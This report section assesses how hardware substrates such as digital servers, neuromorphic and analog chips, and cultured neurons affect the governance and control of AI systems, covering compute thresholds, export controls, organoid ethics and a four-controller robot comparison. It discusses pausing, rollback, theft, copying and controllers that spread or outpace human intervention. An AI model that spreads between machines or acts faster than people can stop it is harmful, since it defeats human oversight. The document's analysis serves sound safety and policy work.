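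For skills as simple as today's, freezing untrained cultures would make more sense than freezing trained ones. Zhou and colleagues' neurons took about 90 days to mature, but the five episodes of the navigation task took less than 40 minutes. If a culture developed a fault, its owner could thaw an untrained one and train it the same afternoon, though everything else the old culture had learned would be lost. The approach would also depend on freezing mature cultures successfully, and German and colleagues report that earlier attempts to restore full electrical function to neurons matured in a dish had failed.

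## Check which laws and duties of care apply

An owner can replace a faulty culture with an untrained one only if they are free to throw the old one away. Laws and ethical duties can limit what owners may do with a system, and some laws let a government stop one. Many of these rules depend on what the system is used for, but others depend on its hardware: how much computation its training took, which chips it runs on, and whether its working part grew from a donor's cells.

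### Counting the arithmetic

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. For a language model that uses all its weights on every token, the total is roughly

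*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens comes to 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the line. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the computers that hold it.

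A developer can calculate this figure before training begins, which makes it a convenient threshold. But it measures computation rather than ability, and better training methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. The Act allows for this by letting developers contest the presumption and letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it.

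Other duties in the Act do not depend on compute. A program that screens job applicants normally counts as high-risk, however small it is. Its provider must document its design, training and data, and build it to keep logs and let people interrupt it. The Act takes effect in stages, so an assessor should check which duties already apply.

### Export controls

Governments can also restrict who gets the chips. The United States scores AI processors for export by a formula it adopted in 2023:

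score = 2 × *M* × *b*

Here *M* is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and *b* is the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs an export licence for China and a number of other countries, and some weaker chips need one too.

Until June 2026, export law affected AI almost entirely through rules on chips, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The Commerce Department then used export law to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It sent an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it immediately needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce had often sent such letters to companies selling chip technology to China.

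Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter's restrictions went much further, covering every foreign person in the world.

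The main legal doubt is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. A customer sends a prompt and receives text, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that Commerce does not already have the power to do so.

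Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Commerce couldn't convincingly reply by pointing to distillation, in which a foreign rival trains an imitation from the model's answers. When a company shows a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the form that a computer runs, the rules don't treat this as an export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Abilities can leak through distillation, but it takes a great many answers, so it would justify a limit on bulk use better than a ban on asking one question.

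Rozenshtein thinks the weights themselves fit export law best, but a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, because ordinary customers never receive the weights.

Members of Congress (2026) asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* whether Commerce had skipped the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 Act requires. In July, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau told a House committee that no interagency review was needed (S&P Global, 2026). One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the restrictions a week later, so the question may remain unsettled.

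American developers still officially need no licence to release a model. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary government review of up to 30 days and expressly created no licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress argues that the letter to Anthropic made the review voluntary in name only.

Whatever a court might have decided, the letter worked because one company controlled access to both models. A letter to the manufacturer would have much less effect on 100,000 chips that customers already had, each with its own learned state. Export law is simpler to apply to a chip or a CL1 than to a hosted model, because it is clear when a physical object crosses a border. But once the object has crossed, the exporting country has little control over it.

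### Do neuromorphic chips escape these rules?

*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that current AI rules largely don't fit neuromorphic systems, for three reasons. Compute thresholds are set in floating-point operations, so they don't count spikes. On-chip learning keeps changing the weights, which makes the system harder for auditors to freeze, replicate or inspect. A chip that learns from whatever it senses also has no fixed set of training data for its provider to document.

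Their main example for the point about compute is NorthPole, a chip from IBM. Sixteen NorthPole cards ran a language model with 3 billion weights at 28,356 tokens a second. Each card used 42 watts, compared with 700 for Nvidia's H100 graphics processor. But NorthPole doesn't use spikes or learn. It runs a finished model with weights rounded to four bits, so the training took place on other hardware, where anyone can count the operations in the usual way. If the model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.8 × 10²³ operations, less than 2% of the European threshold. The model falls below the threshold because it is small, and would on an H100 too. An auditor can also inspect its weight file like any other.

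Kashif and colleagues suggest that NorthPole needs about a hundredth as many operations as the H100. This is hard to accept, because a network with 3 billion weights needs roughly 3 billion multiplications per token on either chip. NorthPole more likely saves energy by doing simpler arithmetic and keeping the weights beside the circuits that use them.

They also warn that export controls may miss neuromorphic chips entirely. But the American formula counts whole-number as well as floating-point operations, and the rule's list of examples includes neural and in-memory processors. NorthPole performs about 100 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 1,600. The chip falls below the main threshold because it is less powerful than the chips the rule was written to control.

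Operations are harder to count on a chip that actually computes with spikes, but regulators could count each spike arriving at a connection as two operations. Intel says that Hala Point, its largest neuromorphic machine, can handle 380 trillion such events a second. At full speed, it would perform 2.4 × 10²² operations in a year and take about 400 years to pass the European threshold. Leaving spikes uncounted would therefore miss very little computing at present. The more serious worry is that a system could learn efficiently enough to become highly capable with far fewer operations, though an ordinary digital model could do that too.

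The argument about changing weights is much better if it is limited to chips that learn in use. The owner of a single Loihi 2 can switch learning off and copy the tables. But if a company sells a thousand robots that learn in people's homes, a certificate issued at the factory will soon not match any of them exactly. European law partly allows for this. The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that adapt after release, and a provider can describe planned changes in advance so that they don't trigger a new assessment. That would suit a chip that only adds prototypes, because the provider could state the maximum number and test the effect of adding them. Describing the changes in advance would be very difficult for an analog chip that adjusts all its weights.

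Kashif and colleagues propose that such chips report a weight-change ratio:

*R* = weights changed in a given period / total weights

If the Loihi 2 object-recognition system stores one new prototype out of a possible 300, *R* is 0.33%. A sudden rise in *R* would be a useful warning on a chip that should have stopped learning. But *R* does not show whether a change matters, since labelling a mug as a laptop raises it as much as labelling the mug correctly. The chip would also count only changes made by its learning rule, so drift in an analog memory would go unreported. The other proposed measure, energy used per answer, is good for comparing efficiency but a poor guide to risk, because a more efficient chip can do the same harm with less electricity.

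Their concern about data also applies to any system that learns in use, whatever its hardware. If a street camera learned from passers-by, its provider could not list the training data in advance, and the passers-by would not have agreed to take part. Keeping every frame would give auditors a record but would intrude further on privacy.

Of the three laws that Kashif and colleagues list as binding, only the EU AI Act is in force. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 American executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act never passed. Kashif and colleagues also cite the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 as an example of export controls based on compute. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule would have restricted exports of the weights of models above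 a compute threshold. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

### Cells from a donor

A living computer may also come under the AI Act. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines classify biological systems as "machine-based" if they provide computing capacity, so a CL1 that screened job applicants in Europe would probably have to meet the same requirements as a conventional program that did so. The Act exempts systems built only for research, an exemption that covers almost all current work with living neurons.

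Separate rules apply to the cells, but they mostly cover how laboratories obtain them. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026), Britain's Human Tissue Act 2004 requires consent for the storage and use of donated tissue but excludes material created outside the body. It therefore covers a skin sample but not the 800,000 neurons a laboratory grows from it. The United States has a similar gap. Its research institutions have separate committees for human subjects and animals, and organoids are neither, as the bioethicist Hank Greely points out in The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics*. In its guidelines, which are widely used but are not law, the International Society for Stem Cell Research reports no current evidence that organoids are conscious or feel pain, and asks researchers to stay alert as the tissue becomes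 more complex.

Donors usually give broad consent to future research, but someone who gave a skin sample for medical research ten years ago probably didn't imagine that a company would rent out neurons grown from it. The 2025 Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) notes that some donors may object to computing in particular, for example because they see it as creating artificial life. Laboratories could offer donors a list of uses to accept or refuse, or contact them again when a new use arises, but this costs money, and some donors would rather be left alone. Withdrawing consent may have no practical effect once a laboratory has turned the sample into a cell line. An assessor should ask the supplier for the original consent form and check whether it covers computing and commercial use. Even a good form may not answer the questions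 Iyer raises in *Is OI the New AI?* about whether donors could claim a share in what a living computer produces and who would be liable for its mistakes.

In November 2025, *The need for a global effort* (Pasca and colleagues, 2025) called for a permanent international process to follow the field and offer guidance. A few days later, scientists, ethicists and patient advocates met at Asilomar, California. An attendee told The Transmitter, in *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation?*, that they agreed the tissue was still too simple to need immediate action. The conference report suggests deciding in advance which combinations of size, complexity and function should trigger a compulsory ethical review.

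The Nuffield Council also considers new legislation premature and prefers guidance. In October 2026 it was assembling an alliance to write that guidance, according to its *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*. All this work concentrates on organoids. Guidance limited to strictly defined organoids could exclude the CL1, the best-known living computer on sale, because it uses a flat culture.

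### Might the tissue be owed care?

Whether an owner has duties to the tissue itself depends mainly on whether it could be sentient, meaning able to have feelings such as pain or pleasure. Nearly all experts think today's organoids are not sentient. Organoids lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that many neuroscientists consider essential for consciousness in mammals. They also lack the sense organs, muscles and internal body conditions that nervous systems evolved to manage.

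The first reason for caution is that there is no agreed test for consciousness. The Asilomar report points out that the largest organoids have one to two million neurons, about as many as a honeybee, and that scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that bees are sentient. Neuron count alone is weak evidence of sentience. The human cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people born without one are conscious. A bee's neurons are also organised to steer a body, unlike neurons that have grown together in a dish.

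One argument against sentience in neural cultures is that they lack senses and muscles, but living computers weaken it because their designers supply substitutes. The Nuffield Council lists a connection to an outside environment among the features that could make sentience more likely. Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues, who named the field in *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (2023), want to connect organoids to cameras and other sensors, and even to organoids of the retina. Current cultures seem highly unlikely to be sentient, since a single odour reading on a six-by-six grid provides very little experience, if any. That conclusion will become less certain if the technology succeeds.

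Behaviour would be a poor guide to whether a culture of living neurons needs welfare protection. Before Britain extended its animal welfare law to crabs and octopuses, a review judged them by eight criteria, some about their nervous systems and some about their behaviour. A culture has no visible behaviour until a decoder translates its spikes into actions, and an engineer could write a decoder that made any burst of activity look like flinching.

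If a culture might be sentient, its owner would need a good reason to kill it, but staff could still stop it in an emergency by disconnecting the decoder. This prevents the culture from affecting anything outside the dish and leaves the cells alive, so staff should be free to do it at once, without asking an ethics committee. Otherwise, a company could use the culture's welfare as an excuse to keep a profitable system running.

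Resetting is the main difficulty, because for a culture it means destroying the tissue and starting again with another. The Asilomar participants asked how people should think about creating and destroying neural tissue for computing, but did not settle the question. The other methods of control raise the same problem, because somebody would have to justify making and discarding every untrained culture used for comparison and every frozen spare.

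The law on laboratory animals is a workable model. British researchers may kill the animals, but they need a licence and must show that the likely benefit justifies the harm. They also decide beforehand what signs of suffering would end the experiment. The owner of a living computer could do something similar now with little effort, by writing down who may end a culture's life support and for what reasons. If evidence of suffering ever appeared, care for the culture might be a reason to stop.

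Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues make a parallel argument about digital systems in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024). They see a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests that matter morally. Many such arguments assume that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, not on what it is made of. Critics think consciousness may require a living body, which would make a neuron culture a stronger candidate than any language model. A model's statements about its feelings are weak evidence, because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly in case the models' welfare matters. Storing the weights costs very little, so an owner who is unsure whether a digital model's welfare matters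 can stop it immediately and still run it again later.

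## A worked assessment: the same skill on four machines

Suppose a company needs a controller for a small wheeled robot that crosses a room to reach its charger. A sensor detects whether the charger is to the left, straight ahead or to the right, and the controller turns the robot left, moves it forward or turns it right. The company has four candidates: a network on a digital server, a digital neuromorphic chip, an analog chip that learned the task on its own hardware, and a neuron culture that learned it through feedback. All four reach the charger equally often, so differences in ability don't affect the comparison.

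Each of these controllers is plausible. Schottlender and colleagues report that in 2000, researchers connected neurons from a lamprey, a jawless fish, to a mobile robot. *Adaptive motor control and learning in a spiking neural network* (2018) used a chip with 256 analog neurons for motor control. In *S2Act* (2026), a network on Intel's Loihi chip directed a team of small wheeled robots in an indoor arena. The researchers trained that network in simulation and had to rescale its activity to suit the chip.

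Nobody seems to have tested all four machines on one task. The closest comparison is *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Robot Control with Intel's Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025), which ran a robot-control network on a graphics processor and a converted version of it on Loihi 2. The neuromorphic version responded faster and used 12.3% as much energy for the network's own operations, but the paper describes a trade-off between energy and performance. Making the four controllers perform equally well would therefore take some work, which this example assumes has been done.

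### Rating the four machines

The table describes what each machine allows, which may help or harm the owner. "Observed" entries rest on an experiment or a real event, "simulated" entries on a detailed circuit simulation, and "inferred" entries on reasoning from how the hardware works. The robot's motors accept at most ten commands a second.

| Property | Digital server | Digital neuromorphic chip | Analog chip that learned in place | Neuron culture |
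|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Easy, because the weights are a file (observed) | Easy with learning off, because a second chip can hold the same numbers (inferred) | Partial, because the weights fit another chip badly until it retrains (simulated) | Impossible today, because nobody can read or set the synapses (inferred) |
| Speed | Ten moves a second, because only the motors limit it (inferred) | About ten moves a second, because one decision takes 88 milliseconds (observed) | Ten moves a second, though the circuit could decide thousands of times (simulated) | One move every 6–12 seconds, because the signals and feedback take that long (observed) |
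| Inspection | Complete, with exact reruns (observed) | Complete, though recording can slow the chip (observed) | Good but inexact, because measured weights contain errors (observed) | Poor, because about 60 electrodes serve 800,000 neurons (observed) |
| Theft | Easy, because a stolen file runs on any computer (observed) | Fairly easy, but the thief needs a similar chip or a simulation of one (inferred) | Harder, because the weights work properly only with their own chip (inferred) | Hard, because the thief must keep the cells alive and the owner will miss them (inferred) |
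| Pausing and rollback | Exact, from a checkpoint (observed) | Exact, if somebody has saved the chip's tables (inferred) | Approximate on many designs, because writing a weight is imprecise (observed) | Neither, because the tissue keeps changing (observed) |

Eleven of the twenty entries are based on observations, but these come from different machines doing different tasks. The analog column has the weakest evidence. Its copying and speed entries come from Jin and Chaffey, whose circuit exists only in simulation and was used to classify flowers, not to steer a robot.

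The 88 milliseconds come from *The More the Merrier* (2026), which ran a robot-control network of about 30,000 neurons on Loihi 2, without a robot attached. In *SpikingNav* (2026), the part of a navigation system that handles vision and the target needed 2.13 billion clock cycles per sample on Thruster-V2, another digital neuromorphic chip. At 625 million cycles a second, that is 3.4 seconds, nearly 40 times as long. The networks do different jobs, so the times can't be used to rank the chips, but they do show that an assessor can't guess a system's speed just from knowing that it is neuromorphic.

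### Three dangers

If the company mainly fears theft by outsiders, the culture ranks first, followed by the analog chip, the digital neuromorphic chip and the server. Limits on network traffic won't change this order, because the skill is so small. Jin and Chaffey's whole network has 42 connections with six-bit weights, or 252 bits, which would cross a one-megabit-per-second connection in a quarter of a millisecond.

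The order is based on a thief who comes in over the network. A server can sit behind locked doors and steer the robot by radio, as the Loihi chip did in *S2Act*, but anyone who takes a robot with an analog chip mounted on it gets the chip too. The thief would then have one working controller, whereas a stolen weight file would provide one for every robot the thief had.

Now suppose the robot sometimes turns the wrong way near a staircase, and engineers have to find out why and correct it. This task nearly reverses the order of the machines. On the server, engineers can replay the moment of the mistake, change one unit, test the repair on a copy and go back to the checkpoint if it makes things worse. The digital neuromorphic chip is almost as convenient with learning switched off. However, *The More the Merrier* reports that the software that loads a network onto Loihi 2 doesn't always divide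 it among the chip's cores in the same way. A monitor attached to a particular core could therefore be reading different neurons after a restart.

On the analog chip, the engineers would probably correct the mistake with more training, and in some designs each correction wears the chip out a little. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) puts the lifetime of its memristors at between a million and a billion writes. Jin and Chaffey's training run made 3,600 updates to each weight (120 flowers, 30 times over). Memristors that lasted a million writes would survive about 277 such runs, plenty for occasional repairs. But if the robot kept learning at ten updates a second, those memristors would wear out in about 28 hours, and ones that lasted a billion writes would wear out in about three years.

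The culture ranks last. Engineers could measure how often it makes the wrong turn, but they would be very unlikely to find out why or to be able to undo a failed repair.

The last danger is a controller that spreads or acts faster than people can respond, and these two risks need separate rankings. In a fleet of a thousand robots that exchange software, a bad digital controller would spread from one robot to the next in perfect copies. A digital neuromorphic controller would spread among robots with compatible chips. An analog controller would be degraded by the transfer, but it could still be dangerous because a controller that steers badly still drives the motors. A trained culture couldn't spread at all. For spread, the culture is therefore safest again, with the analog chip second.

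When the problem is speed, the analog chip no longer ranks second. A person who sees the robot heading for the stairs needs perhaps a second to press the stop button. In that time, each of the three electronic controllers can make ten more moves, and a robot travelling at 20 centimetres a second gets that much closer. When the culture controls the robot, the person can usually step in before the next move. With motors that accepted commands faster, the analog chip could become much harder to supervise than the Loihi 2 network, because Jin and Chaffey's cells settle in 0.12 milliseconds.

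An overall score would hide all of this. If a company gave each property one to five points and added them up, it would be assuming that a stolen controller matters as much as a robot falling down the stairs. It would also count easy copying only once, although copying helps both thieves and repair engineers.

### Does one fact explain most of the table?

Copying, theft, inspection and rollback are all easy with the server, hard with the culture and in between with the chips. A plausible explanation is that all four depend on how easily the learned state can be separated from its hardware, since each requires getting that state out first. Speed, the fifth row, doesn't depend on this, because the two neuromorphic systems above both keep their weights as ordinary numbers but run at very different speeds.

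Four machines in the expected order are weak support for any theory, though. A better test is to look for systems that have some of the four properties but not others.

In Jin and Chaffey's analog circuit, a digital code sets each weight, so an owner could save the codes and later load them back into the same chip. The chip should then behave as before, as long as its components haven't changed. The same codes may work badly in a different chip. The circuit therefore supports rollback well but copying poorly, even though the owner can read every code exactly.

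Designers can also separate the properties on purpose. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford and Saravanan, 2024) describes ways to make leaked weights inconvenient to use. One method makes a model stop working properly if anybody rounds its weights to fewer bits, which people often do to fit a model on a cheaper machine. Another ties the model to a trait of the authorised hardware, such as how many clock cycles an arithmetic operation takes. The owner can still read, study and restore the weights, but a thief has to find the right hardware or adapt the model. Clifford and Saravanan report negligible overhead when the model runs. They don't claim that the lock is unbreakable, and a thief with enough time could presumably retrain the model. The owner also needs an unlocked original in case the authorised hardware fails, and has to guard that copy as carefully as if there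 were no lock.

The most interesting exception is a partly living system. In *Computing with Living Neurons*, Kim, Dou and colleagues (2026) grew motor neurons from mouse stem cells, made them sensitive to light and placed them on arrays of 128 electrodes. They stimulated each culture with ten patterns of light pulses in random order. Over an hour and 3,600 examples, a linear readout learned to identify each pattern from the neurons' firing rates. With the most suitable type of culture, its accuracy averaged about 80% early on, compared with 10% for guessing.

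The tissue served as a reservoir, so the trained skill was in the readout, a digital file. According to the separability theory, the skill should therefore be easy to roll back. Kim and colleagues tested a fixed readout for 12 hours, and its accuracy fell after the first hour or two. The file had not changed, but the tissue had drifted, and after about four hours its responses to different patterns had begun to overlap. An owner could therefore restore the previous night's readout perfectly and find that it no longer worked. A faint background light, pulsing once a second, kept the neurons' bursts in step with the patterns. With it, the readout stayed above 60% accuracy for about six hours, roughly 3.5 times as long as without it.

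Copying, on the other hand, went better than the theory predicts. Kim and colleagues took a readout trained on an "expert" culture and adapted it to a "student" culture with similar spontaneous activity. They recorded the student's responses to a small number of patterns and calculated a transformation *T* that lined them up with the expert's. The student's readout was then

*W*_student = *T*⁻¹ *W*_expert

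and the team went on training it from there. Within about ten minutes, it did better than a readout trained from scratch on the same student ever did, and after an hour it was about 20% ahead. The overall saving in training time was 80%.

This is a real but limited transfer of skill between living systems. The experts were among the best performers, each pair of cultures was of the same type, and only the digital part moved. The method would not transfer what a culture like Zhou and colleagues' had learned in its own synapses. It does change the advice about theft. The owner of such a hybrid should protect the readout file before the tissue, because someone who stole only the tissue would have an untrained reservoir, while someone who stole only the readout could perhaps get it working on a similar culture in minutes.

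Inspection only partly fits the theory. Researchers can't study a system's state unless they can read it out, but much about large language models remains unexplained even though every number in them is available.

Separability is a good first guess, but it combines several questions. Inspection requires reading the state. Rollback also requires writing it back to hardware that hasn't changed in the meantime. Copying and most theft require the state to work on other hardware. A digital server meets all of these conditions and a self-taught culture meets none, so these two extremes make the theory look better than it is. For anything in between, an assessor should ask separately whether the state can be read, restored and used on other hardware.

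### Brain-like designs and brain-like chips

Some AI safety writers have argued that "neuromorphic" AI is especially dangerous. Their argument is easy to misapply to this table because they mean a design copied from the brain, whatever hardware it runs on. LessWrong's *Neuromorphic AI* defines it as AI with most of its functionality copied from the human brain. Such a program could run on the digital server, and a neuromorphic chip can run a network with little basis in biology.

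In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought programmers might learn enough of the brain's principles to build a working intelligence without properly understanding it. He preferred a mathematical approach, since a student who works out the answers in an exam probably understands more than one who copies a classmate. LessWrong adds that a whole brain emulation, a digital copy of a particular person's brain, should at least reproduce human values faithfully, whereas a loose imitation might not.

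Bostrom's worry about understanding seems right, but it no longer applies only to brain-like designs. In the same article he raised the same objection to brute force, which uses large amounts of computing power to make up for a lack of insight. Today's language models owe a great deal to brute force, and their developers can explain only part of what the models do. His objection also has little to do with hardware. A poorly understood design would be just as mysterious in living tissue as on a digital server. It would be much harder to study in tissue, though, because the owner of a digital program can at least copy, record and restore it while trying to understand it.

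David Jilk, Seth Herd and colleagues replied to such criticism in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017). They argued that nobody can fully verify any artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as versatile as a person, because the world is too unpredictable to check every action in advance. A brain-like system might even be safer, since people could compare it with human minds. They suggested building in social drives, such as caring for others, and rewards that wear off once the system has had enough, as hunger does after a meal.

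The first half of the reply holds up well. Verification is a problem for every design, and Bostrom's mathematical route hasn't produced a capable system that anyone can prove safe. The second half depends on copying the right parts of the brain. One of the co-authors has since concluded that this approach is inadequate, even for a fairly human-like AGI. Human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, and people with normal instincts have taken part in atrocities. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, still describes the problem as open in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*.

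Rager and Webster write about self-assembled networks of tiny wires, which are an extreme case of the analog column, since no two are alike and researchers can't yet train one by rewiring it directly. Rager and Webster's most distinctive worry is about who could make these networks. Ordinary processors need cleanrooms and very precise equipment, so governments can keep track of the few factories that produce the best ones. That tracking would no longer work if hobbyists could buy a kit and make a useful network from a drop of liquid. Rager and Webster compare the problem to 3D-printed weapons.

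A network that is hard to copy could therefore still be hard to contain, if many people could make and train their own. The four-machine table doesn't cover this case, because it starts with one trained machine and an owner. For now the danger is remote, since these networks soon forget what they learn. Rager and Webster expect people to train them with the help of an external digital device. That device would give overseers something familiar to inspect and regulators something to monitor, although an ordinary computer might be enough for the training.

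They also consider the objection that researchers could simulate neuromorphic hardware on ordinary computers and study its safety there. They answer that large physical systems are often too hard to simulate, and that even a perfect simulation would need new interpretability methods. The second point is stronger, because reading a network's state isn't enough to understand it.

### Would anyone choose hardware for its safety?

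Developers choose hardware for its performance and cost, so even if one kind were safer, they might not use it. Rager and Webster expect the profit motive to favour capability over safety in neuromorphic computing. They found that a 97-page review of the field had just one paragraph on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. In a later summary, they think advanced AI is less likely to emerge from nanowire devices than from conventional hardware, partly because so much investment goes into conventional designs.

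This objection is probably correct for the most capable systems, because a developer who gave up exact copies would lose customers to a competitor who trained a system once and copied it. Buyers would complain that the culture is slow and that nobody can duplicate it, though these are its main safety advantages.

It is less convincing for small devices. Rager and Webster expect neuromorphic hardware to be the first choice for specialised equipment that must run on very little power. If they are right, assessors will find these chips in robots and sensors because they save electricity, whether or not anyone considered control when choosing them.

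A law could require a safer substrate, but the table doesn't show one. Requiring hardware that can't be copied, to prevent theft and spreading, would also take away the exact reruns and checkpoints that engineers need to correct a fault. It makes more sense to add specific restrictions to hardware that people already want to use. For example, the robot's owner could keep the digital server, lock its weights to that machine and limit the motors to one move every six seconds near the stairs. Near the stairs, the controller would then be almost as slow as the culture. It would also be harder to steal, and the owner would still have a checkpoint.
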